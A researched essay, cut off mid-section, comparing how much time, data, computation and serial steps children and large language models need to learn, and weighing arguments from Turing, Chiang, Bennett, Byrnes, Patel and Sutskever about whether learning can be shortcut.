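# Human learning time, neural network training time, and whether learning can be shortcut

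## What is being compared: years, experience, computation and steps

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training sets those values from examples. A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and produces a probability for each possible continuation. Companies train such models in weeks or months. A child takes several years to speak fluently and well over a decade to reason and act like an adult, but in that time hears only a tiny fraction of the number of words used to train a model.

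People have drawn opposite lessons from this contrast, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because "learning time" refers to several quantities that can change independently.

### How a network learns

Text enters a language model as tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and averages about three quarters of an English word. Training starts from more or less random parameters and then repeats a short cycle.

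First the network makes a prediction. It receives "the cat sat on the", say, and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training software then looks up the token that really came next and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was:

loss = −ln(probability given to the correct token)

If a network has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and spreads its probability evenly, it gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 200,000, and the loss is about 12.2. The loss falls to 0.69 if that probability rises to one half, and to zero if it rises to one. The software then calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this process with new text.

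In practice, the software averages the loss over a large batch of text before each adjustment to the parameters, which is called a step. Each step starts from the parameter values that the previous step produced, so the steps must happen one after another, even if many computers share the work within each step.

Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of general text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining Trinity Large, a model from the American start-up Arcee AI, on 17 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on something narrower. For Trinity Large, this meant learning to follow instructions from 20 billion tokens, about 1/850 as many as in pretraining, according to the model's download page (Arcee AI, *Arcee Trinity Large*).

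An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) trained its models for four epochs on a dataset of 2.5 billion tokens, so the models processed 10 billion tokens, but only 2.5 billion of them were new.

A model can also learn a task without any training steps. If it is given three English words with their Welsh translations, then a fourth English word, it will often supply the Welsh. This is called in-context learning. The model's parameters don't change, and the new skill lasts only while the examples remain in its input. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) compares this to a child learning the rules of a new board game at school.

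The last term is the prior, which is whatever a learner assumes or knows before it meets the data. A child who hears "rabbit" as an animal runs past assumes the word names the animal, without considering whether it means the ears or the running. A network with random parameters starts with very little prior knowledge, but pretraining gives it a great deal, which is why fine-tuning needs so little text. How much data a learner needs therefore depends heavily on when one starts counting.

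### Four quantities in one training run

In one small run, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The run took 9.9 hours on 80 GPUs, the chips used for most training of this kind, and consisted of 50,863 steps of about 0.70 seconds each. It used roughly 10²¹ arithmetic operations (FLOP), which is a one followed by 21 zeros. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, and a calculation from the chips' reported working speed gives nearly the same result.

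So the run took 9.9 hours of calendar time, 100 billion tokens of experience or data, 10²¹ FLOP of computation and 50,863 serial steps. The same researchers also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using 160 GPUs. Data and steps both grew fivefold. Computation grew about ninefold, because the model was also bigger. Calendar time grew only fourfold, to 40 hours, because the larger run used twice as many chips.

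"Can learning be shortcut?" is a separate question for each of these.

In calendar time, a shortcut means finishing the same learning sooner, and spending more money can achieve this up to a point. Lucas Atkins of Arcee AI told VentureBeat that pretraining Trinity Large took 33 days and would probably have taken two to three months on Nvidia's previous generation of chips. But faster chips don't reduce the amount of text a given training recipe requires.

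Learning from less experience means reaching the same ability from fewer examples. This is usually called sample efficiency, or data efficiency when the examples form a fixed body of text, and it is the measure on which children look so impressive.

A shortcut in computation would produce the same result with fewer arithmetic operations. It can conflict with a shortcut in data. Four epochs over a small collection use less text than one epoch over a collection four times the size, but require as much arithmetic.

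Training in fewer serial steps usually means using a larger batch in each step, so that more chips can work in parallel. How far larger batches can reduce the number of steps is a separate question from how much text the model needs in total.

Someone who insists that learning can't be hurried and someone who has just seen it hurried may well have different quantities in mind, whether years, experience, computation or steps. A convincing argument that learning requires a minimum amount of one doesn't show that it requires a minimum amount of the other three.

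### The counts for a child and for a model

The usual figure for a child's exposure to language is about 100 million words by age 13. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, use it as the data limit in a contest to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. They start from an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, which gives 24 to 84 million over twelve years, and round up. The count includes speech the child overhears.

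The underlying numbers come from daylong recordings of American children under about four. Each child carried a small recorder in a pocket, and software estimated the number of adult words spoken nearby. The total at age 13 is therefore an extrapolation, and how much children read later in childhood can only be guessed.

Frank's soft upper bound is a million words a month, and his lower estimate, for children who hear little speech, is 100,000. By age 13, these rates give about 156 million and 16 million words. Reading widens the gap in adulthood. Frank thinks a literate 20-year-old may have taken in as many as 400 million words, compared with 30 million for a person at the low end who doesn't read.

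The numbers for models are more exact when developers publish them, but many don't. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's model family, gives 33 trillion training tokens for the larger model, V4-Pro. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 and about 15 trillion for the Swiss model Apertus-70B. For Apertus, it also lists 4,096 GPUs and about 6 million GPU-hours, or 61 days if every GPU ran without a break. Meta's Llama 3 had already reached 15 trillion tokens in 2024, according to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

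Trinity Large is convenient to compare with the child because information about its training data and training time is public. The Decoder, citing the company, also reports that training took 33 days on 2,048 GPUs.

| | Child, birth to age 13 | Trinity Large, pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 13 years | 33 days |
| Language | About 100 million words (Frank's rates: 16 to 156 million) | 17 trillion tokens, or about 13 trillion words |
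| Computation | About 4×10²³ FLOP, very uncertain | About 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP |
| Serial steps | No agreed counterpart | About 140,000 |

The two computation figures and the step count are arithmetic from published numbers, and the child's computation needs the explanation given below.

On these figures, the model took in about 130,000 times as many words as the child. With Frank's two rates, the ratio would be roughly 80,000 or 800,000. Other published ratios differ, mostly because they compare different people with different models. In 2023 Frank put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude (1,000 to 100,000 times), when the largest training set he mentioned, known only from a leak, held 3.6 trillion tokens. Warstadt and colleagues put it at three or four orders of magnitude. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts it at close to a million times. He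 compares about 200 million tokens from birth to adulthood with the tens to hundreds of trillions he believes the leading models use, though the upper part of that range is an outsider's estimate.

Partway through training Trinity Large, Arcee AI raised the batch size to 134 million tokens, or about 100 million words. A single step at that size used as much language as a child hears in 13 years, and the whole run took some 140,000 steps.

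### Reading time and brain time

An adult reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need about 170,000 years to read a modern training set of 30 trillion tokens, a round number a little below the DeepSeek and Qwen3 figures. At three quarters of a word per token, the set contains 22.5 trillion words, which would take 90 billion minutes to read. A model gets through the same text in weeks or months because thousands of chips process different parts of it at once. There is no known way to divide reading among many people and then combine what they learned in one person's brain.

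Comparing computation gives a very different result, though the estimate for the brain is uncertain. The main source, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), summarizes research for the funder Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith asked how many operations per second would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do.

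Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals another. He thinks each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If each signal takes 1 to 100 operations to represent, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks the same range plausibly covers the changes in the brain that make up learning, although he calls them a significant source of uncertainty.

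Within that range, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. These figures estimate how much computation would be enough with the right software, which possibly nobody knows how to write. He says they don't measure the brain's "equivalent" in computer terms, an idea he finds ambiguous, and the true minimum could be lower than any of them.

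Thirty years is a little under a billion seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain would get through about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The ends of Carlsmith's range turn this into anything from 10²² to 10²⁶. (The table's figure for a child is the same sum over 13 years.)

OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without publishing its training computation, which outsiders usually estimate at about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. That is about twenty times the central figure for a brain over 30 years. The largest training runs since then have used more, but some recent models have used less. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token, and the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a total of about 10²⁵ FLOP. Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters, and its total is very near the brain's 10²⁴.

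All three figures lie within the range of uncertainty for the brain, so it isn't clear whether these models or a brain used more computation, even though the gap in words is enormous on any of the published estimates. A brain seems to do far more arithmetic for each word it hears than a model does for each token, although most of a brain's activity at any moment has little to do with words.

### Three readings of the same figures

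The first position is that learning takes time and has no shortcut, because a capable mind has to be built through long experience, which machines also go through, only faster. The second position is that children show far less data can be enough, so today's training methods are wasteful and much better ones must exist. The third position is that the comparison is unfair, because people only seem to learn from little if you don't count what evolution supplied and what the senses take in.

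## The case that learning takes time and has no shortcut

Alan Turing (1950) suggested building a simple machine and educating it, because writing an intelligent program by hand would be slow. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in typed conversation would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years to write it, provided that they discarded none of their work.

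Turing reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the state at birth was simple, like a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that a programmer could write a "child machine" and leave the rest to teaching. If the first machine learned badly, the experimenter would change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that fixes it.

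Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He also pointed out that the parts of a computer most like nerve cells ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. At that speed, twenty years of schooling would take about a week, but Turing didn't draw this conclusion and treated the extra speed only as a margin of safety. A machine taught by a human would still spend most of each lesson waiting, because the teacher would talk at the usual pace.

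### Chiang's twenty years

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) contains a much blunter claim about the years that learning takes. Its "digients" are digital creatures that live in a virtual world and learn from the people who raise them. Ana, who has spent years raising a digient called Jax, asks a company that wants superhuman AI to pay for moving the digients to a newer computing platform, but the company turns her down.

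She later reflects that those years produced everything the company was looking for: ease in the real world, creativity with new problems, and judgment good enough to trust with an important decision. She believes that "experience isn't merely the best teacher, it's the only teacher", and that anyone who wants the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world has to spend twenty years on it, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible".

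This is a character's thought, but Chiang has also said it himself. *Life experience is incompressible*, a post by the blogger bnnyng, reports a talk at the Santa Fe Institute in which Chiang said that life experience has no shortcuts. He added that, for a learner, dealing with unintelligent things can't replace dealing with intelligent ones. He also thought that artificial creatures would need a virtual world with full physics, because bodily experience comes before intelligence.

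His later comments on real AI make a different argument. In an interview with Crockett (2025), *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, he accepted the description of large language models as a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning that they rephrase a low-resolution copy of what people have written. He said that they don't reason, that more data and computing power seem to bring diminishing returns, and that AI systems have no preferences. In *Technological Futures* (2024), a conversation with the artist Agnieszka Kurant, he said he suspects real intelligence requires consciousness. Models have become far better at mathematics and programming since the 2025 interview, so his remark about diminishing returns looks weak now. But he could still say that a language model has had no experience, fast or slow, and that its successes therefore aren't evidence against Ana's claim.

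The novella contains two large exceptions to Ana's rule, one of which is copying. Human parents have to start again with every child, but Ana accepts that the owner of a digient can take a snapshot of it and duplicate it without limit, although each copy would still have a lifetime behind it. Twenty years is about 10.5 million minutes, so a million copies of a mind that took twenty years to educate would average about ten minutes of upbringing each.

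The other exception is speed. Ana tells the company that once there are enough digients to keep one another company, a whole society of them could run faster than real time, at what she calls "hothouse speeds", though she isn't sure this would produce the geniuses the company wants. On her account, digients have to be raised in real time because they need human company. Elsewhere she dismisses the idea of leaving a different breed of digient alone in a hothouse, because someone would still have to spend time with them before they became productive.

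### What "incompressible" means

In computer science, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the record can print it.

The definition concerns length, not time. A computer copies a terabyte of coin tosses as quickly as it copies any other terabyte. So Ana's reason, taken literally, doesn't support her conclusion. It's also doubtful as a description of experience, since much of daily life, such as breakfast, repeats with little change. And a machine needs to reproduce only the abilities gained over the twenty years, which may have a far shorter description than the years themselves.

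Chiang's own blurry JPEG analogy implies that compressing a huge body of text preserves some of it. His defender would say that good judgment depends on exactly the details that the blurring removes. That may be true, but it's a claim about what common sense consists of, and it can't be proved or disproved with the mathematics of compression.

### Facts that a learner has to be told

A better argument starts from information. Suppose a key is in one of eight boxes, and someone who knows which one will answer only yes or no. The best plan is to halve the possibilities with each question, which takes three questions, because 2³ = 8. In general, k answers can tell apart at most 2ᵏ possibilities. Singling out one of M equally likely possibilities therefore takes at least

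log₂ M bits

where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A lucky guess can beat this once, but no strategy beats it on average.

The limit matters, for example, when a child learns names. A child can't work out from a dog itself that English speakers call it "dog", so the child has to get the word from someone else. There are about 2.4×10¹⁸ ways to match twenty objects with twenty names, so learning the right match takes at least 61 bits of information, however clever the learner is.

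A learner with a good prior needs fewer bits, because a possibility it already gives probability p takes only log₂(1/p) bits to learn. The loss in language-model training measures the same thing in different units. Facts that follow a pattern also take fewer bits than arbitrary ones, and an ideal learner such as Solomonoff induction, which the next section describes, could infer many of them from very little data.

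Turing had noticed a limit of this kind. He wrote that if a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every "no". If the poem has 250 words and the child must pick each from 10,000 equally likely words, each word takes about 13.3 bits, so the whole poem takes about 3,300 yes-or-no answers. With the most efficient questions, half of the answers are "no", so the child receives about 1,650 blows to learn a poem that takes two minutes to read aloud. Turing concluded that the teacher needs other, "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving instructions.

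The child ends up with the same poem by either method, and only the time differs. That's also the trouble with using log₂ M to defend the twenty years: it sets a minimum number of bits, and how long they take to arrive depends on the channel. The minimum isn't very high, either. Matching 40,000 words with 40,000 meanings takes about 550,000 bits, or 70 kilobytes. By a common rough estimate, English carries about one bit per letter, so the 100 million words a child encounters by age 13 carry around 500 million bits, nearly a thousand times as much. (The 70 kilobytes leave out grammar and the work of forming the meanings in the first place, so the true minimum for a language is higher.)

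The defender's best reply is that many facts can't be learned by any fast method, because nobody has recorded them. Someone has to find out, for example, how a particular colleague takes criticism or what a new drug does to people over ten years.

### Results that take a long computation

A learner also has to work things out, and some results take a great deal of work. A complete table of perfect play for chess endings with seven or fewer pieces fills many terabytes. Its shortest description is tiny, because the table follows from the rules of chess, which fit on a page. But computing the table from those rules takes an enormous amount of computation.

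In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett published a measure of this property, which he called logical depth. In *Dissipation, Information, Computational Complexity and the Definition of Organization*, he describes it informally as the number of steps in the path connecting a thing with its plausible origin. More formally, an object's depth is the running time of a program that produces it and is close to the minimum length.

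The words "about as short" need care, because a program can always contain a full copy of the object and simply print it. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, give a definition that excludes this trick:

depth of x at significance b = the shortest running time of any program that prints x and that is compressible by at most b bits

A program that contains the whole chess table runs quickly, but it doesn't qualify because one could compress it by terabytes. The short program that works from the rules qualifies but is slow, so the table is deep. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, since the program that simply prints it is already about as short as possible.

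Bennett returned to the idea in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), where he compares programs to explanations. A program that can be shortened by s bits contains s bits of arbitrary assumptions. An object is deep when every explanation of how it could have arisen quickly needs many such assumptions.

Depth suits Ana's argument much better than incompressibility does, especially because of what Bennett calls the slow growth law. A fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do it only with low probability. If an adult's common sense is deep and an untrained network is shallow, no quick procedure can reliably get the network to common sense. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) relates depth to computational irreducibility, which is close to the idea of "no shortcuts". A process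 is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome faster than by running it through all its steps. Ana might have done better to say that experience is irreducible.

Even so, a mind could require a vast amount of computation without requiring decades. Depth is measured in steps, and a faster machine can do the same steps in less time. It can also do some of them in parallel. Steps that depend on the ones before them must be done in order, but each may still be quick. Pretraining Trinity Large took about 140,000 sequential updates of about twenty seconds each.

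The slow growth law also allows fast learning when the learner starts from something deep. In an example from Bennett (1994), a flask of sterile nutrient soon fills with bacteria if a single bacterium is added. Otherwise, the same change would have to wait for life to begin, which took geological time. The flask fills quickly because the first bacterium is already the product of a very long history, and copying a deep object hardly changes its depth. *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* (2010) states the law in reverse: if a simple process produces a deep sequence, it must have started from a deep one.

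Human writing is plausibly a deep source of this kind, though nobody has proved it. A network that trains on it starts with what people have worked out over thousands of years. Copying a trained network, as in the flask example, leaves almost nothing to compute. The term "wise" from Bennett's 2012 essay fits here, since he uses it for an object that is deep and makes many other deep objects quick to produce.

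A defender of the view that learning has no shortcut can fairly answer that the quick learner inherits the result of time somebody else spent. That's a good reason to doubt anyone who expects common sense to appear quickly from nothing, but it doesn't follow that the next learner has to spend that time again.

A long history also doesn't guarantee depth. Bennett describes a simple simulated system that grows deeper at first and much later becomes shallow again. By then it has lost the evidence of its history, and a quick program can reach the same state without going through that history. He thinks the Sun has similarly lost nearly all trace of its past sunspots. People also forget most of their days. If twenty years leave a person with a fairly modest set of habits and expectations, there may be a quicker way to produce them.

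Nobody can derive the figure of twenty years from the theory. Depth isn't computable. Proving that an object is deep takes exponential effort, and proving that it's shallow is impossible. Antunes and colleagues also found sequences of strings in which raising the significance b by one bit lowers the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function. Common sense may well require a minimum amount of computation, but nobody knows how much.

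### Learning by acting and waiting

Some things can be learned only by acting. For *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior*, Held and Hein (1963) raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a small carousel. One kitten walked, turning the carousel, while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to put out their paws towards an approaching surface and to avoid an apparent drop. The riding kittens didn't, but they caught up within days once they could move freely in the light.

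Turing accepted a version of this point. He thought a child machine could do without legs and perhaps without eyes. He cited Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing as an infant, as evidence that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

A company can record experience once and then train on the recordings in parallel, thousands of hours at a time. This works well for text and video, but a recording contains only the results of what the recorded person did. A film of someone driving doesn't show what would have happened if they had braked a second later. A learner that makes different choices needs to find out their results some other way.

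Feedback may also take a long time to arrive. Suppose a farmer wants to find the best of sixteen sowing dates, and each harvest shows only whether the crop went in too early. With one field, the farmer can halve the possibilities every year and finish in four years, which is the log₂ M limit with a year's wait for each bit. With fifteen fields, the farmer can try fifteen dates at once and finish in one year. Parallel trials use more land to save three years, but the farmer still has to wait for a harvest, however many fields there are.

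Copies of one machine can act at the same time and pool what they learn, like a farmer with many fields. Where someone understands the rules well enough to write a simulator, the wait for the harvest can also shrink (a later section looks at how much these methods save in practice). The best examples for the view that learning has no shortcut are therefore cases where no one can write the simulator and later choices depend on earlier results. Finding out whether a friend keeps a promise for five years takes five years. In Ana's society of digients, members running at hothouse speed could answer one another quickly, but they would be learning about other digients, and people might behave quite differently.

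This is the only one of the three arguments in which the minimum is a length of time. But it applies only to particular lessons, and children get feedback within seconds on much of what they learn.

### A mind in a body and a culture

AI researcher François Chollet made a related argument in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, which disputes the idea that an AI could rapidly make itself more and more intelligent. In his own summary, quoted by Crivello in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet writes that intelligence is situational. A brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks the environment currently limits people's intelligence more than the brain does, and that most human intelligence is in civilization rather than in individual brains.

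One of his examples is a human baby's brain surgically placed in an octopus's body. He expects that the brain would fail to control the body and soon die, because human brains come specialized for human life.

Chollet's essay helps the case for slow learning, although it isn't about how long learning takes. If ability comes from a whole system, speeding up one part doesn't speed up the rest. A scientist who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for experiments, deliveries and colleagues.

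Parts of the essay also support the other side. Anything that civilization has stored outside people's heads is comparatively easy to copy, and within weeks pretraining gives a network a large share of what people have written. The defender can reply that much of a culture isn't written down. Surgeons and carpenters still train as apprentices, partly because books can't convey how hard to press. But that's an argument for giving machines bodies and practice, and it doesn't establish how many years of practice they would need.

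### Why human childhood is long

The arguments so far apply to learners in general. Children also have limits of their own, only some of which have counterparts in machines.

A child learns with a brain that is still developing. In early childhood, the brain forms far more connections between neurons than an adult has, and it later removes many of them. The fatty insulation that speeds up signals keeps spreading into a person's twenties. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the brain takes 20% of the energy an adult uses at rest and 65% of a newborn's. The anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues proposed in 2014 that children's bodies grow slowly for years because their brains need so much of the available energy. An ordinary artificial network, by contrast, has all its parameters from the first training step.

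Young children spend about half their time asleep, and the brain appears to use part of that sleep to strengthen and reorganize memories. New memories depend at first on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and many gradually come to depend on the cortex instead. *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) used artificial networks to explain why this shift should be gradual.

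Researchers taught a small network facts about various animals and plants, including that birds fly and fish swim. Then they taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. Trained on the penguin facts alone, the network learned them quickly but lost some of what it knew about other animals. It learned them more slowly when they were mixed with the older facts, but it kept its earlier knowledge. So machines also need to mix new lessons with old ones, but they don't have to wait for a night's sleep to do it, because a computer can rehearse at any hour and as fast as its chips allow.

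Limited waking hours and the speed of speech and reading only partly explain the length of childhood. A childhood's worth of language, taken as 100 million words, would take about 11,000 hours to say at 150 words a minute. A 13-year-old has been awake for roughly 60,000 hours, so someone could in principle say all those words to a child in under two and a half years of waking time. The child might not be able to learn from them at that rate, however, because the brain is still developing and children need sleep, practice and rest.

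School timetables and custom also affect how long an education takes, so its usual length doesn't show how short it could be. Good tutoring gives some idea of how much faster students could learn. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, ran a randomized trial with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving. Half the students started with the tutor and half with the class. The researchers had designed the tutor carefully and supplied it with worked solutions. The median gain between tests taken before and after the lesson was more than twice as large with the tutor. Students spent a median of 49 minutes on the tutored lesson, compared with an hour in class.

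That is roughly two and a half times as much learning per minute. The same rate almost certainly wouldn't hold for everything, because the lessons covered two narrow topics, the students were already good at learning from explanations, and the tests came straight afterwards, before they had time to forget. If it did hold, twenty years of learning would take eight.

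## The case that far less data could be enough

A child hears about one word for every 130,000 that Trinity Large read, and still learns to hold a conversation, plan a day and pick up a trade. Many people who study AI think this proves that a machine could also manage with far less data. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People reach general competence from a tiny fraction of the data that goes into a large language model.
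2. They do this with brains, which are physical objects.
3. So some physical learning procedure turns a small amount of data into general competence.
4. A computer with enough speed and memory could carry out the same procedure.
5. So a machine could learn from as little as a person does, and perhaps from less, because brains evolved under limits that engineers don't face, such as a narrow birth canal and a small supply of energy.

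The claims about physics are hard to dispute unless one thinks minds depend on something other than brains. The weakest step is attributing the result to a learning procedure. A child might need so few words only because evolution has already built a great deal into the brain, or because the senses supply data that a word count leaves out (the next section discusses both replies). In that case the argument proves only that a well-prepared learner exists, and a machine that copied the brain's way of learning without its preparation might still need an enormous amount of text.

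People can also know that something is possible without knowing how to do it. Chemists have known since the 1880s that bacteria in the roots of peas and clover turn nitrogen from the air into fertilizer at ordinary soil temperatures. Factories still do the same at about 450°C and 200 times atmospheric pressure.

### Byrnes's undiscovered method

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, predicted that large language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do. His test for AGI is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He expects an AI to pass this test using a different, "brain-like" method that nobody has discovered yet.

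His main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure, and he believes it starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything it knows. The instructions for building it can't be very long, because people have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. Yet people with this one brain design invented science, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that their developers make up for this with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

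He guesses that the new method could match a person's ability and speed, and even train from scratch, on something like one consumer gaming graphics card. He also estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022, which would reduce GPT-4's roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP to 2×10²². In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-center chips and to train a random network to an adult level in a couple of weeks. Ten Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed for two weeks perform about 1.2×10²² operations, so his figures are at least consistent with one another.

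They are also very low. Byrnes's training run would fall near the bottom of the range that Carlsmith's estimates give for thirty years of brain activity. Byrnes explains why in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where he starts from Carlsmith's method of counting signals between neurons and treats the brain's computation as an upper bound.

So the forecast rests mostly on how much computing Byrnes thinks the brain does. He has said that sample efficiency isn't his main reason for it. A method could learn from as little data as a child does and still need a data center, so someone can accept the existence argument without accepting the forecast about the graphics card.

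Critics object that it is unfair to compare a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours with a network that starts from nothing, because the teenager also has some 18 years of earlier experience. Byrnes agrees, but replies that engineers are free to give a machine the same advantage. They could let a general learning program spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then give it 30 hours in a car. Nobody has run this experiment, but he says no known program would come out of it driving as well as a person, since otherwise the self-driving companies would have taken that easier route. Some of his critics answer that a large enough network might manage it, but would be too big for the computer in a car.

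He also points to deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no sign language to learn from but created a grammatical one among themselves when schools brought them together in the 1970s and 1980s. A language model trained on data without grammatical language wouldn't start to produce it. Work by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel (2017) is a partial counterexample. Their simulated agents, which had to cooperate, developed a code with consistent meanings without any human text, though it was far simpler than a human language.

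One objection is that with so much money at stake, someone should have found the method by now. Byrnes concedes that valuable ideas rarely go unnoticed for long, but he can point to exceptions, such as suitcases with wheels. Another objection is that researchers have tried several quite different network designs that perform about equally well, which suggests that design matters less than the amount of data and computation. That result could equally mean that all these designs share the same flaw.

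### Patel on the price of a new skill

Dwarkesh Patel is less specific about what a better method would look like. He argues that people are on "a different scaling curve" from today's models, and that enlarging the models therefore wouldn't close the gap (his calculation is explained in a later section). He also doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data in the last few years. He thinks they have improved mainly because companies have given them more and better data.

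He includes reinforcement learning in this. A model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. He sees this as using computation to produce good examples. It works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. At a success rate of one in a hundred, a thousand attempts yield about ten good examples, but at one in a billion they almost certainly yield none. Companies pay human experts to show the model how to solve such problems so that it starts to succeed sometimes.

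Patel's evidence comes from the firms that supply these experts, such as Mercor and Surge. They advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write sample market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who produce example answers, write marking schemes and explain their reasoning. The industry earns billions of dollars a year. In a common training method, the model also attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

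These are his own estimates, and a job listing shows what a company wants to buy, which may be more than a model needs in order to learn. If millions of customers will use a skill, it can be worth paying for the thousandth example to remove a few rare mistakes. Still, this comparison is fairer than counting words from birth, because pretraining has already given the model a broad education before the experts arrive. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

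Through in-context learning, a pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual. Patel's case is therefore strongest for skills that have to last and work reliably, and weaker for those a model can pick up from a page of instructions.

Patel also argues from competition between companies. The research group Epoch AI found that models anyone can download were only about four months behind the best private ones. Patel thinks rivals catch up quickly because they can collect data by asking a leading model questions, whereas they can't see the technical tricks used to train it. That's plausible, but companies also publish many of their methods and hire one another's staff, so one would expect a short lag even if better methods had produced much of the progress.

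### Sutskever on mathematics and programming

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Generalizing means doing well in situations that differ from those in training.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, in which contestants race to solve set problems. One practices for 10,000 hours, works through every known problem and becomes one of the best in the field. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, but with even more practice, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate extra ones. This would explain why a model could win contests and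 yet, in his example, bring back one bug while fixing another. Models have become much better at programming since then, which weakens the example, but his point was about how much practice their skill had required.

He then considers the objection that people learn quickly because evolution prepared them. He accepts this explanation for sight, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. He recalls that at five he could probably recognize cars well enough to drive. But our distant ancestors didn't write programs or do algebra. He thinks that if people also learn these skills quickly and reliably, the most likely explanation is that they have a better general method of learning.

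This is probably the best support for the weak step in the existence argument, though it doesn't settle the matter. Mathematics is recent, but the abilities it draws on, such as language, a sense of space and a memory for sequences, may be very old. People also developed notation and teaching over centuries and kept what human brains could learn, so mathematics isn't a neutral test of how well people learn.

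Sutskever's own account also gives evolution a role. When a model works through a long problem by reinforcement learning, it usually gets a score only at the end. A value function estimates how well things are going along the way. A chess player who carelessly loses a piece, for example, knows the move was bad before the game ends. Sutskever suspects that emotions do something similar for people. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. He thinks value functions would make training faster but aren't the main thing missing.

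Sutskever believes he knows something about what is missing, but he wouldn't discuss it, because companies no longer share such ideas freely. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and revealed very little. He called people "a proof that it can be done", but cautioned that individual neurons may do more computing than researchers think. If that matters for learning, copying the brain's efficiency would be harder.

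### How little data could ever be enough

The brain shows that a certain level of efficiency is possible, but not where the limit is. A theoretical answer comes from Solomonoff induction, an ideal way to predict any sequence of ones and zeros, which the American researcher Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s.

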